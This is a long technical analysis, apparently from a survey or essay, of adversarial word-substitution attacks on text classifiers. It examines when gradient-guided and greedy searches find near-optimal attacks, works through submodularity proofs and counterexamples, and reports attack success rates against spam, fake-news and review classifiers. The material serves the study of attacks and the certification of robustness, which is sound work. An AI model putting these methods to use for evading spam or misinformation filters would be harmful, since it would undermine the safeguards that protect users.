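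Another way to reduce the harm from bad estimates is to use the gradient only to decide where to make changes. Lei and colleagues take this idea from the *Gauss-Southwell rule* for minimising a function by coordinate descent. The rule picks the variable with the steepest slope, in either direction, to adjust next.

Nutini, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Coordinate Descent Converges Faster with the Gauss-Southwell Rule Than Random Selection*, prove how much the rule can help. They assume that the slope along each variable changes at a rate of at most L, and that the function is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least some amount μ everywhere. With n variables, a step on a randomly chosen variable multiplies the expected gap to the minimum by at most 1 − μ/(nL). With the Gauss-Southwell rule, the factor is at most 1 − μ₁/L, where μ₁ measures strong convexity in a different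 norm and lies between μ/n and μ. The guaranteed progress per step is therefore between 1 and n times as large as with random selection.

For example, take a sum of 100 quadratic functions, each of a different variable. If they all have curvature 1, then μ₁ = 0.01, which equals μ/n, and the rule has no guaranteed advantage. If one has curvature 1 and the other 99 have curvature 1,000, then μ₁ = 1/(1 + 99/1,000) ≈ 0.91. This is about 91 times μ/n, and the guaranteed progress is larger by the same factor.

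None of this carries over to text as a theorem, because the proof requires a convex function and steps of any size, while a text search has a fixed list of substitutes and a score that is generally not convex. A large gradient at a position means that moving the embedding in some direction would change the score, but there may be no permitted substitute in a useful direction. Suppose the gradient at position A is (3, 0) and its only substitute moves the embedding by (0, 1), while the gradient at position B is (1, 0) and its only substitute moves the embedding by (1, 0). Choosing the position with the larger gradient selects A, where the estimated gain is 0, over B, where it is 1. Ranking words by the effect of deleting them has the same weakness.

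Algorithm 3 of Lei and colleagues works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the target label's probability with respect to each word's embedding.
2. Select the five positions where the gradient vector is longest.
3. Test every combination of permitted substitutions at those five positions, including combinations that leave some of the words alone.
4. Keep the text with the highest score. Repeat until the score reaches 0.7 or the text reaches the limit on changed words.

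The joint search in step 3 can find combinations that exact greedy search misses. In the earlier example, exact greedy search ended at −0.8. Algorithm 3 would test the better pair directly and reach +0.3 if both positions were among the five.

The number of combinations in the joint search grows quickly with the number of substitutes per word. Lei and colleagues allow up to 15 substitutes per word, which could mean 16^5 = 1,048,576 combinations in a single round. With three per word, there are 4^5 = 1,024. Their search ran faster than exact greedy search, so either their filters left most words with very few substitutes or their code tested fewer combinations than the pseudocode requires.

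They compared three methods on a convolutional network, a type of classifier that detects short patterns of words. All three used the same substitutes. The score-guided method is the exact greedy search of Kuleshov and colleagues. The pure gradient method chooses substitutes by the first-order estimate, which is additive, so finding its best set of m changes is easy. These are the attack success rates when the methods could change up to 20% of the words:

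| Dataset | Score-guided greedy | Pure gradient | Algorithm 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News (real or fake) | 28.4% | 12.8% | 45.4% |
| Trec07p (spam emails) | 24.9% | 3.4% | 45.3% |
| Yelp (reviews) | 45.0% | 9.1% | 55.9% |

In these tests, Algorithm 3 took between a fifth and just over a quarter of the time of score-guided greedy search. The pure gradient method was even faster but succeeded far less often. It does not use the true score to choose substitutes or to account for interactions, so both kinds of error probably contribute to its lower success rates.

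Algorithm 3's advantage over score-guided search is harder to interpret because Lei and colleagues left 5% dropout switched on during the attack. The classifier randomly disabled some of its units each time it ran, so the same text could get a slightly different score on each query. They point out that the gain from changing one word may be too small to distinguish from this noise, while changing five words at once gives a clearer difference. They say this partly explains why their method did especially well on the convolutional classifier.

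Noise is particularly harmful to a search that picks the highest of many scores. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest-scoring of 1,600 useless substitutions will appear to gain about 0.03, and will usually beat a substitution with a real gain of 0.01. This may help explain why the success rate of score-guided search on News rose only from 26.2% to 28.4% when the limit rose from 5% of words to 20%. On a classifier without dropout, the gap between the two methods could be much smaller.

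The pseudocode also checks the limit on changed words only at the start of each round, so the last round can exceed it by up to five words. If the code does the same, this would favour Algorithm 3 on short texts. The pseudocode needs a stopping rule for rounds in which the unchanged text scores best. Without dropout, the next round would compute the same gradient and select the same five positions, so the search would repeat forever.

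Finally, unlike score-guided search, Algorithm 3 both selects positions by gradient and searches them jointly. The comparison does not include a joint search over five random positions, which would have shown how much the gradient contributes.

### How accurate the estimate is in transformers

Cardoso and colleagues tested the estimate on token replacements in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. They were searching for prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside the model. For 50 features, they took prompts from earlier searches and generated 64 replacements from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest. They recorded the gradient rank of each replacement that increased the activation.

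Improvements were spread almost evenly over the shortlist's 1,024 ranks, so a token near the top was not much more likely to help than one near the bottom. The top ranks still accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain, because the estimate sometimes put an exceptionally good token there.

The gradient can still be useful over the whole vocabulary despite the even spread, because the first test covered only tokens that the gradient ranked highly. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the full vocabulary, they found more improvements among those with better gradient ranks. They also tried tokens to which the model assigned a high probability of coming next. Many of these improved the prompt despite middling gradient ranks, and so did some at the very bottom of the ranking. The tokens at the bottom were mostly punctuation and formatting, which the gradient seems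 to rank too low systematically.

Work on attribution patching gives more precise error figures, although they concern changes to internal values rather than to the tokens themselves. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects in each test, they measured the average error as a share of the range of true effects. It ran from 7% for Gemma 2 2B on a number-comparison task to 69% for the smaller Pythia-410M on factual recall. In both tests, replacing one input token with a random one produced the changes in internal values.

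Most of the error came from curvature in how the rest of the network responded, rather than from curvature at the component itself. The curvature from the rest of the network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. The estimate can therefore be unreliable even when a particular ReLU or softmax has little local curvature.

Zhang and Wang reduce the error by adding the curvature term that the first-order estimate leaves out. In the v − v² example, this correction would give the exact answer. It cut the error on the number task from 7% to 0.6%. But in one test on Pythia-410M it raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the step was too long for even a second-order approximation. Dividing the step into five parts and correcting each one brought the error down to 18%.

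This correction is of little use for choosing substitutions. The curvature term differs for each substitution and takes extra backward passes to compute, so the correction loses the main advantage of the first-order estimate. Testing the substitution with one query takes less compute and gives the true score.

The estimate can also be quite accurate. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) scaled down the internal representation of one token at one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and measured how much less likely this made the correct answer to a maths problem. The median effect was within about 10% of the first-order prediction. But the experiment used only eight worked solutions, and errors in individual cases could be much larger than the median suggests. Scaling down a representation also differs from replacing it with another word's.

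The estimate's accuracy can vary greatly even between models built for the same purpose. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and true effects in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. The correlation was 0.95 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.09 (not statistically significant) in π0.5. The estimate would therefore have guided a search well in GR00T N1.7 but hardly at all in π0.5.

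An attacker or tester can check which case applies by running a random sample of substitutions through the victim model and comparing the results with the gradient estimates. The sample should include substitutions that the gradient ranks low, because testing only the shortlist would not reveal good substitutions that were left off it. Kramár and colleagues use a similar check for attribution patching. They test the highest-ranked components exactly, then test random groups of the rest to put a statistical limit on the size of any effects they missed.

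## When greedy search is provably close to the best

Even with exact scores, greedy search can miss the best text because substitutions interact. How far its result can fall short of the best depends on the kind of interaction, and for some kinds, a proven limit on the shortfall holds for every text.

### Additive scores

When substitutions do not interact, as in a linear classifier, the best text with at most m changes uses the m substitutions with the largest gains, at most one per position. Exact greedy search makes these substitutions one per round, starting with the largest gain. It finds the same text if the score is the probability of the wrong label, because that probability rises whenever the total gain does.

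The search has to measure the actual gain from each change. The classifier in the "brilliant and funny film" example was also linear, but a search that ranked words by deletion still missed the best single change.

Greedy search is optimal for every additive score if and only if the permitted sets of changes form a *matroid* (Filmus and Ward, 2012, *Monotone Submodular Maximization over a Matroid via Non-Oblivious Local Search*). Laitila and Moilanen (2015) call this general result the Rado-Edmonds theorem. In a matroid, removing changes from a permitted set always leaves a permitted set, and a smaller permitted set can always gain a new change from a larger one and stay permitted. A limit on the number of changes satisfies both conditions, as do some other constraints.

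Greedy search can miss the best result if a rule forbids changing two neighbouring words. Suppose three words in a row have substitutes that gain 2, 3 and 2. Greedy search changes the middle word, gaining 3, and the rule then stops it from changing either of the others. Changing the outer two instead would gain 4.

### Diminishing returns

Suppose a topic classifier has four detectors for sport, each of which turns on if the text contains at least one word from its list. The score is the number of detectors that are on, and it starts at zero. Three substitutions are available, each at a different position. Substitution A turns on detectors 1 and 2, B turns on 3 and 4, and C turns on 2 and 3.

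On the original text, C gains 2. After A it gains only 1, because detector 2 is already on, and after A and B it gains nothing. Functions that count how many things a set covers always behave like this.

Let g(S) be the rise in the score when the attacker makes all the substitutions in a set S, so that g of the empty set is 0. The function is *monotone* if adding a substitution never lowers it. It is *submodular* if, whenever T contains S and c is not in T,

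g(S ∪ {c}) − g(S) ≥ g(T ∪ {c}) − g(T).

In words, c never gains more after the additional changes in T than it did before them.

With a limit of two changes, the best choice is A and B, which turns on all four detectors. A, B and C each gain 2 as a first change, so greedy search could pick any of them. If it picks C, the second change adds only 1, and the search ends with three detectors on, or 75% of the best score. Giving detectors 2 and 3 slightly more weight than the others would force greedy search to start with C.

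### Why greedy search gets at least 63% of the gain

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that when the objective is monotone and submodular, greedy search achieves at least 75% of the best possible value with two substitutions, and at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, with any number. The proof compares O, the best set of m substitutions, with S_i, the greedy set after i rounds.

1. Adding S_i to O cannot lower the score, because g is monotone. So g(O) ≤ g(O ∪ S_i).
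2. Build O ∪ S_i by starting from S_i and adding the members of O one at a time. By diminishing returns, each adds at most what it would add to S_i directly. So g(O ∪ S_i) is at most g(S_i) plus the sum of these m separate gains.
3. Greedy search picks the largest available gain, so none of the m gains exceeds g(S_{i+1}) − g(S_i).
4. Together, these give g(O) − g(S_i) ≤ m × [g(S_{i+1}) − g(S_i)].

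The left side is the gap that remains after i rounds. The next round therefore closes at least 1/m of it, leaving at most a fraction 1 − 1/m. The gap starts at g(O), so after m rounds it is at most (1 − 1/m)^m × g(O), and

g(S_m) ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/m)^m] × g(O).

The guaranteed share is 100% for one change, 75% for two, 67% for five and 65% for ten. As the number of changes m grows, (1 − 1/m)^m rises towards 1/e ≈ 0.37, so the guaranteed share falls towards 63%.

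If greedy search makes twice as many changes as the set it is compared with, the same argument guarantees at least 1 − 1/e², or about 86%, of that set's gain. For example, a greedy attack that changes 40 words gets at least 86% of the best possible gain from changing 20.

No fast algorithm has a better general guarantee. Filmus and Ward cite proofs that improving on 1 − 1/e is NP-hard, and that an algorithm limited to querying the score would need exponentially many queries to do so.

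### One substitution per position

The proof assumes that the attacker can combine any m substitutions, but a text can't contain two substitutes for the same word. The substitutions fall into groups, one for each position, and the attacker may take at most one from each. This constraint is a *partition matroid*, and under it the guarantee for greedy search falls to 1/2.

Suppose position 1 offers u, which turns on detector x, or v, which turns on detector y. Position 2 offers only w, which turns on x. Each gains 1 on the original text. If greedy search takes u, then w gains nothing and v is no longer available, so the search ends with a total gain of 1. Choosing v and w would have gained 2. Step 3 of the proof fails here because the best remaining member of O is v, and greedy search cannot choose it.

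This is the worst possible case. Fisher, Nemhauser and Wolsey proved in a 1978 companion paper that greedy search always reaches at least half of the best gain under any matroid constraint. *Revisiting the Greedy Approach to Submodular Set Function Maximization* (Goundan and Schulz, 2007) gives an example with the same structure as u, v and w, and a short proof of this bound for partition matroids.

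Let G be the final greedy set and O the best set, each with one substitution at every position. The first two steps of the earlier proof show that g(O) is at most g(G) plus the gains from adding each member of O to G. By diminishing returns, each member of O gains no more when added to G than it would have in the round when greedy search changed its position. It was available in that round, so the substitution that greedy search chose gained at least as much. The gains from adding the members of O to G therefore sum to at most g(G), so g(O) ≤ 2g(G).

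Most attacks also limit the total number of changes. The two limits together still form a matroid, so the guarantee of 1/2 remains.

*Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes word substitution as a problem with a partition matroid constraint, but gives 1 − 1/e as the guarantee for ordinary greedy search. The u, v, w example contradicts this guarantee, since greedy search reaches only 50% of the best possible value there.

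Another algorithm, *continuous greedy*, does reach 1 − 1/e under any matroid constraint. It gives every substitution a probability, starting at 0, raises the probabilities in small steps in whichever permitted direction most increases the expected score, and finally rounds them to a definite choice. In the example, as soon as w has some probability, detector x may already be on, so u is worth less than v. The algorithm therefore raises the probabilities of v and w.

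Filmus and Ward obtain the same guarantee without fractional choices. They run greedy search and then swap substitutions one at a time, using a modified score that favours sets that keep most of their value when some members are removed. Their faster version comes within ε of 1 − 1/e, and its running time grows as r⁴n/ε³, where r is the number of positions and n the number of substitutions. For a 20-word text with eight substitutes per word and ε = 0.1, that is about 26 billion steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, while exact greedy search needs at most 1,680 queries for the same text.

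### Searches in a fixed order

The proof of the 1/2 bound compares substitutions only with others at the same position, so the bound holds whatever order the positions are taken in. Goundan and Schulz call a search that takes the groups (here, the positions) in an arbitrary order "locally greedy" and show that it has the same guarantee. A search in random or reading order therefore also reaches at least half of the best gain if the score is monotone and submodular, the search tests every substitute at each position, and there is no limit on how many words it can change.

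A search that visits positions in a fixed order has no such guarantee when the number of changes is limited. If the limit is one change and changing the first position gains 0.01, the search makes that change even if changing another position would gain 0.9.

The search also has to retest the substitutes as the text changes. PWWS picks one substitute per position using gains measured on the original text, and it can end with far less than half the best possible gain. Suppose each of ten positions has two substitutes. One turns on a detector shared by all ten positions, which adds 1.01 only once, and the other turns on a detector specific to that position, which adds 1. PWWS picks the shared detector at every position and gains 1.01 in total. A search that retests the substitutes picks the shared detector at one position and the separate detectors at the other nine, for a total of 10.01.

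### Choosing positions instead of substitutions

Lei and colleagues avoid the partition constraint by treating positions as the items. They define f(S) as the best score reachable at the positions in S. Since f is defined for any set of positions, the only constraint is a limit on the number of positions. The function f is monotone because the attacker can always leave an extra position unchanged. If f is also submodular, greedy search over positions reaches 1 − 1/e of the best gain.

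This algorithm differs from exact greedy search because each time it considers a new position, it can choose different substitutes at all the earlier ones. In the u, v, w example, it could choose u first and then switch to v when it adds position 2. Lei and colleagues conclude that greedy search achieves the bound in polynomial time, but they count computing each value of f as a single step, and the number of queries this takes can grow exponentially with the size of S. An attack that keeps its earlier choices fixed has only the 1/2 guarantee.

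Submodularity is also harder to establish for positions than for substitutions. Suppose position 1 offers one word that turns on detectors a and b, and another that turns on c. Position 2 can turn on a, and position 3 can turn on b. The number of detectors that are on is a submodular function of the substitutions. But adding position 2 to position 1 leaves the best score at 2, while adding it to positions 1 and 3 raises the best score from 2 to 3. With all three positions available, position 1 can switch to the word that turns on c, while positions 2 and 3 turn on a and b. So f is not submodular, even though every detector has diminishing returns.

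### Between additive and fully overlapping

The 63% and 50% figures are for the worst submodular functions. *Submodular Maximization Under A Matroid Constraint* (2018) notes that greedy search often does much better in practice and sometimes comes close to the best solution. One explanation is *curvature*, the largest share of its original gain that any item can lose once other items have been chosen. If the curvature is c, greedy search reaches at least 1/(1 + c) of the best gain under any matroid constraint.

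An additive score has c = 0, and the formula gives 100%. If a substitution can become completely redundant, as w does after u, then c = 1 and the formula gives 50%. If other changes never take away more than a fifth of any substitution's gain, then c is at most 0.2 and the formula gives at least 83%.

### A large gain may still leave the label unchanged

All these guarantees are about how much the score rises, but an attack succeeds only if the label changes. Suppose a classifier has two labels, the original text gives the wrong one a probability near 0, and the best permitted text gives it 0.75. The 1 − 1/e bound guarantees that greedy search reaches a probability of at least about 0.47, and the 1/2 bound guarantees about 0.375. Both are below the threshold of 0.5, so the search could meet its guarantee and still fail on a text that some permitted change would get misclassified.

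If the starting probability is near 0 and an attack must raise it above 0.5 to succeed, the 1 − 1/e bound guarantees success only when the best text scores above 0.79. The 1/2 bound cannot guarantee success in this case, because half of a probability is at most 0.5.

The bounds can be more useful for proving robustness, because after a failed search they can rule out texts that were not tested. Suppose the score is known to be monotone and submodular, and greedy search with one substitution per position ends at 0.2 after starting near 0. The best text can then score at most 0.4, so no permitted text changes the label.

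The gains measured during the search can give a tighter upper bound on the best possible score. Since gains only shrink as the text changes, the last measured gain of each unused substitution is the most it could add now. Suppose the search may make three changes and ends at a score of 0.30, and the three largest such gains at different positions are 0.06, 0.05 and 0.03. By the first two steps of the 63% proof, no permitted text scores above 0.30 + 0.06 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.44, whereas the 1/2 bound alone gives a maximum of 0.60.

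The proof that greedy search is close to the best relies on the score being submodular, which depends on what number is used as the score. Suppose the log-odds of the wrong label start at −3 and two substitutions each add 1.5. The probability rises from 5% to 18% and then to 50%, so it is not submodular, because the second change gains more than the first. Greedy search is still exactly optimal here because the log-odds are additive, so it can work well even when the score is not submodular.

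### When the gains are only estimates

The proofs also assume that the search finds the largest gain in every round. Goundan and Schulz analyze the case where the chosen item gains only 1/α of the largest available gain. Each round then closes at least 1/(αm) of the gap instead of 1/m, and the guarantee under a size limit becomes 1 − e^(−1/α). For a partition matroid, it becomes 1/(1 + α).

If every choice gains at least 80% of the maximum, then α = 1.25 and the guarantees are 55% and 44%. If every choice gains at least half the maximum, they are 39% and 33%. A gradient-guided search that tests a shortlist can therefore miss the best substitution in every round and still have a useful guarantee, as long as each shortlist includes one that is nearly as good.

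A search that picks changes by gradient alone has no such guarantee, because its first change can lower the score, as in the v − v² example.

### The submodularity ratio

Many scores are not submodular because some substitutions help each other. Das and Kempe introduced the *submodularity ratio* to measure how far a function is from having diminishing returns. Feldman and Ward (2026), in *On Maximizing a Weakly Submodular Function over a Matroid Constraint*, define it for a monotone function as the largest γ between 0 and 1 such that, for every set S and every larger set T that contains it,

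γ × [g(T) − g(S)] ≤ the sum of the gains from adding each new member of T to S on its own.

The ratio γ is 1 exactly when the function is submodular. It is lower when a group of changes can gain more together than the sum of their separate gains. In the earlier example where exact greedy search got stuck at −0.8, two substitutions gained 0.6 and 0.5 separately but 2.3 together, so γ is at most 1.1/2.3 ≈ 0.48. If two changes have no effect separately but work together, γ is 0, as in the earlier example of masking both copies of "wonderful" in "wonderful, wonderful film".

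Step 2 of the 63% proof is the only one that has to change. The separate gains may now add up to only γ times the joint gain, so each round closes at least γ/m of the gap. After m rounds, greedy search has at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best gain:

| Submodularity ratio | Guaranteed share of the best gain |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 63% |
| 0.8 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0 | none |

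Feldman and Ward cite a proof by Harshaw and colleagues that no polynomial-time algorithm has a better guarantee for a given ratio. *Scalable Greedy Feature Selection via Weak Submodularity* (2017) also gives guarantees based on γ for *stochastic greedy* search, which saves queries by testing only a random sample of the candidates in each round.

Because γ has to hold for every pair of sets, one strongly interacting pair of words can reduce it to 0 even if the search never needs that pair. *Weakly Submodular Function Maximization Using Local Submodularity Ratio* (2020) lets the ratio vary during the search. Suppose the inequality holds with γ = 0.1 in the first of ten rounds and 0.9 in the other nine. The average is 0.82, and multiplying the reductions in the gap from each round guarantees at least 56% of the best possible score, compared with 10% from the lowest value alone.

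### The ratio is not enough for text

The 1 − e^(−γ) bound applies when the number of changes is limited. Feldman and Ward prove that ordinary greedy search has no such bound when it can choose only one item from each group. For any γ below 1, they construct functions on which greedy search's share of the best gain falls towards 0 as the number of items grows.

Applied to text, this means that one position offers two substitutes, v and o, and every other position offers only one. On its own, v gains twice as much as o, so greedy search takes it first. But o makes the changes at all the other positions more valuable, and v does not. As the number of positions increases, the total gain with o grows logarithmically without limit, while the total gain with v levels off.

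The loss depends strongly on γ. For a text with 200 positions and γ = 0.5, their formula gives greedy search about 41% of the best gain, slightly more than the 39% guaranteed under a size limit alone. For γ = 0.2 it gives 8%, less than half of the 18% guaranteed under a size limit. The construction is a reason not to apply the Das-Kempe bound to text, but because the loss grows only logarithmically with length, it isn't evidence that greedy search fails badly on ordinary sentences.

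Feldman and Ward review earlier work that restores a guarantee in two ways. A randomised version of greedy search reaches (1 + 1/γ)^(−2) of the best gain under any matroid constraint, which is 11% for γ = 0.5. Ordinary greedy search reaches at least a third of the best gain under a stricter condition, that other changes never more than double the gain from any single substitution. The search that got stuck at −0.8 violates this condition, because the substitution that gained 0.6 alone gained 1.8 after the change at position B.

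### Does a higher ratio make a classifier easier to attack?

In *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) use the submodularity ratio to describe how "attackable" a classifier is. They try to bound the ratio using how the classifier's output changes with its inputs. A concave function, which curves downwards, has diminishing returns along any straight line, so they expect greedy search to work well on classifiers whose output is smooth and nearly concave.

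For a strongly concave output, their preprint gives a lower bound of μ/L on the ratio, where μ and L are the smallest and largest rates at which the output curves downwards. The argument comes from work on continuous variables, and it does not carry over to substitutions, which an attacker either makes or does not make. Suppose two substitutions change the score by

2a + 2b − a² − b² − 2(a − b)²,

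where a and b are 1 if the attacker makes the substitution and 0 otherwise. This function has μ = 2 and L = 10, so the ratio should be at least 0.2. But either substitution alone lowers the score by 1, while both together raise it by 2. An attacker who can decline a harmful change gains 0 from each one separately and 2 from the pair, so the ratio is 0. If a and b could take any value, moving either one to 1/3 would gain 1/3, and the separate gains would add up to a third of the joint gain. Concavity guarantees that small steps help, but a whole substitution may go too far.

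Wang and colleagues tested the idea on two datasets of coded events. One task was to predict the next step of a computer intrusion from 20 earlier steps, and the other was to predict heart failure from diagnosis codes in medical records. They trained three versions of an LSTM, a network that reads sequences in order. The first was standard. The second had only positive weights, which they argue makes the score submodular. In the third, they replaced strongly negative weights with random positive ones to make the classifier less smooth.

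They attacked each version with a gradient-guided greedy search. With a shortlist of two candidates, and success defined as a probability of 0.5 for the wrong label, the classifiers' accuracy and the average number of changes were as follows:

| Classifier | Intrusion: accuracy | Intrusion: changes | Health: accuracy | Health: changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 96.0% | 2.12 | 93.2% | 2.06 |
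| Positive weights | 88.7% | 1.01 | 93.0% | 1.64 |
| Random replacements | 96.7% | 1.78 | 92.8% | 2.97 |

The version with positive weights needed the fewest changes for a successful attack on both datasets, which fits Wang and colleagues' prediction. The less smooth version was easier to attack than the standard one on the intrusion data but harder on the health records. They attribute this to its behaviour depending more on the data.

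But the experiment is weak evidence about diminishing returns. Exact greedy search, which could run for up to an hour, succeeded with an average of 1.0 to 1.2 changes on all three versions. When one change is enough, exact greedy search tries every possible change and picks the best, whatever the submodularity ratio. The differences in the table therefore mostly reflect how well the gradient identified a strong single change. On the intrusion data, the positive-weight version was also seven percentage points less accurate than the standard one, so its result there may reflect a worse classifier.

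The ratio is also a poor measure of attackability, because it only limits how far greedy search can fall short of the best text, while a classifier's vulnerability depends on how high that text scores. A classifier that ignores its input has a perfectly submodular score but cannot be attacked. One with a ratio near 0 might have many single substitutions that change the label.

A high ratio makes a greedy search more informative, whether the attack succeeds or fails. Bao, Han and colleagues (2022), who include several of the same researchers, use greedy search to certify the robustness of classifiers with categorical inputs, under a mild smoothness condition. For the certificate to be valid, this condition must rule out changes that work only in combination. Ordinary smoothness is not enough, because the quadratic score above is smooth and greedy search would still stop before making either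 change.

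## Do text classifiers meet the conditions?

Lei and colleagues offer two theorems to show that text classifiers can have submodular scores. Both concern f(S), the best score reachable by changing the text at the positions in S. The 63% guarantee for greedy search over positions requires f to be submodular. The first theorem covers a simplified convolutional network and is false, because there are counterexamples that satisfy all its premises. The second covers a recurrent network whose memory is a single number, and it is correct. Neither theorem covers the classifiers that Lei and colleagues attacked in their experiments.

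The abstract of an anonymous version, *Discrete Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, presents the result as proven for "some popular neural network text classifiers". The signed version adds "under simplifying assumption".

### The theorem on convolutional networks

A convolutional text classifier slides a set of filters along the text. Each filter computes a response to every window of h words, and max pooling keeps only its highest response anywhere in the text. The classifier's output is a weighted sum of these maxima. The theorem has four premises:

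1. The score is the weighted sum itself, without dropout and without the softmax function that would turn it into a probability.
2. The windows do not overlap.
3. No output weight is negative.
4. No permitted substitution lowers the response of any filter.

The proof relies on a maximum having diminishing returns. If one word already gives a filter a response of 3, a second word with a response of 2 adds nothing to the maximum. A weighted sum of such maxima also has diminishing returns, as long as no weight is negative.

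This argument fails when a window holds more than one word. For example, a single filter might have an output weight of 1 and two windows of two words each. Window 1 has a response of 0, and each of its words has one substitute that adds 1 to that response. Window 2 has a response of 1.5.

| Words substituted in window 1 | Response of window 1 | Response of window 2 | Pooled maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
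| Neither | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Either one | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The first substitution gains nothing and the second gains 0.5, so returns increase. All four premises hold.

The appendix adds no condition that excludes this case. It gives the proof for one-word windows, then covers wider ones in two sentences, arguing that the case is "essentially the same" when windows do not overlap and that a whole window can take the place of a single word. That would be right if the attacker replaced whole windows, since one change would then take window 1 from 0 to 2. But f counts words, and the attacker has to replace two of them. Premise 4, as printed, also multiplies a filter that covers h words by the embedding of one word, which only makes sense if h = 1. Lei and colleagues may have been assuming one-word windows throughout.

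Without submodularity, the guarantee for greedy search no longer holds. Suppose a third substitution raises window 2 from 1.5 to 1.6, and the limit is two changes. Greedy search makes that substitution first, because it is the only one with a gain on its own, and then no second change helps. This gains 0.1, while changing both words in window 1 would have gained 0.5. If the third substitution added only 0.01, greedy search would get 2% of the best gain.

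The theorem can still fail with one-word windows if a position has several substitutes. The previous section gave an example of an f that is not submodular, in which position 1 could turn on either detectors a and b or detector c. That example satisfies all four premises if each detector is a one-word filter with an output weight of 1.

The last step of the proof wrongly treats the difference between two maxima as the maximum of the differences. Using position 2 to turn on *a* adds 1 to the score if position 1 has turned on *c*. But to turn on *c*, the attacker has to give up the word at position 1 that turns on *a* and *b*, so the best score does not rise.

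In the narrower case of one-word windows and one substitute per position, f is submodular and the 63% guarantee holds. With several substitutes per position, the score is still submodular as a function of the set of substitutions, so exact greedy search gets at least half of the best gain. However, a network with one-word windows can detect only single words, not phrases.

### The theorem on recurrent networks

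A recurrent network reads a text in order and updates a hidden state after each word. In the second theorem, the state is one number:

new state = φ(w × old state + u),

where u depends on the current word. The score is a positive multiple of the final state. The theorem requires w to be positive and the activation function φ to be concave and never decreasing.

For example, let φ(z) = min(z, 1) and w = 1, and suppose the initial state and every u are 0. Two substitutions are available, each of which raises u to 0.7 at a different word. The first raises the final state by 0.7, but the second raises it by only 0.3, to the maximum of 1. A concave function flattens as its input rises, so an increase at one word leaves less to gain at the others.

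The difficulty with several substitutes does not arise here, because every word's effect passes through one number that can only rise with u. The best substitute at a position is therefore always the one with the largest u, whatever the other words are. The attacker never has reason to change an earlier choice of word, and exact greedy search has the full 63% guarantee.

The same property prevents the network from handling negation correctly. If "good" has a larger u than "bad", then "not good" can never score lower than "not bad", so any classifier that handles negation has to violate the conditions.

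Common activation functions violate the conditions too. ReLU turns inputs of −1, 0 and 1 into 0, 0 and 1, so its output rises more on the second step than on the first. The sigmoid and tanh functions are S-shaped and concave only for positive inputs.

### Which premises ordinary networks break

Lei and colleagues used a convolutional network with windows of three words and ran the attack with its dropout switched on. Their recurrent network was an LSTM with 512 hidden units.

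Ordinary training also produces both positive and negative output weights. This is almost unavoidable with two labels, because the prediction depends on the difference between two outputs. If no filter counts against label A in this difference, then no filter counts in favour of label B. Premise 3 could therefore hold for attacks towards A but would fail for attacks towards B unless all the weights were zero.

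A negative weight can create increasing returns. Suppose each of two substitutions turns on its own detector, which has a weight of 0.6, and either one also turns on a shared detector with a weight of −1. Either substitution alone lowers the score by 0.4, but together they raise it by 0.2, because the shared detector's −1 is counted only once.

Transformers break the premises of both theorems. In BERT, attention connects every position to every other, each token has hundreds of hidden values, and the activation function dips slightly below 0 before it rises. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026), a paper on measurements inside such models, lists softmax attention, layer normalisation, nonlinear layers and later attention heads as reasons one component's effect depends on another's state. It adds that more measurements of single components do not help, because an additive model has no term for a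 pair. Likewise, exact scores for substitutions remove estimation error, but no number of single-word tests on the original text can reveal an interaction.

A score may still have diminishing returns when the theorems' premises fail, because those premises are sufficient but not necessary. *Humpty Dumpty* (2020), which studies attacks that alter the text used to learn word embeddings, assumes submodularity to obtain a guarantee for a greedy attack. It acknowledges that the assumption is false in practice but still describes the objective as having diminishing returns. Measurements are needed to tell whether classifiers' scores have them too.

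### One submodular score in 300

Liu and colleagues tested whether classifiers' scores are submodular on 100 random texts from each of three datasets. They used a convolutional network for AG's News, a bidirectional LSTM for the short film reviews in SST-2, and BERT for IMDB, each trained on the dataset it was tested on. The score was submodular for only one of the 300 texts, which came from SST-2. They conclude that the score in word-level attacks is almost certainly not submodular in general.

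This is convincing as a statement about the strict definition. A single violation refutes submodularity, and showing one takes only four scores: those of the text with and without a substitution, before and after some other change. Confirming submodularity is much harder because the inequality has to hold for every combination of changes.

A yes-or-no test doesn't measure how large the violations are. Suppose ten words each have one substitute, which makes 45 pairs, and each pair's interaction is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others. The chance that no pair has increasing returns is then 1 in 2^45, or about 1 in 35 trillion. Almost every text would fail the test, even if all the interactions were too small to affect an attack.

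### The objection from the probability scale

Another problem with the test is that the usual score is a probability, which can have increasing returns even when the log-odds are additive and greedy search is optimal (see the previous section).

The violation can be large. If two substitutions in a linear classifier each add 2 to the log-odds, taking them from −4 to −2 and then to 0, the first raises the probability by 0.101 (from 0.018 to 0.119) and the second by 0.381 (from 0.119 to 0.5).

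For two helpful substitutions in a linear classifier, the violation occurs exactly when the midpoint between the starting and final log-odds is below 0. If the log-odds start at −4, the two substitutions must together add at least 8 to avoid it. An attack starts from a text that the classifier labels correctly, so the starting log-odds are nearly always low enough for the violation to occur.

Harmful substitutions also cause violations. If two changes each lower the log-odds by 2, from −2 to −4 to −6, the first lowers the probability by 0.101 and the second by only 0.016. The second change counts as the larger gain because its loss is smaller. Greedy search would avoid both changes, so this violation doesn't affect the result.

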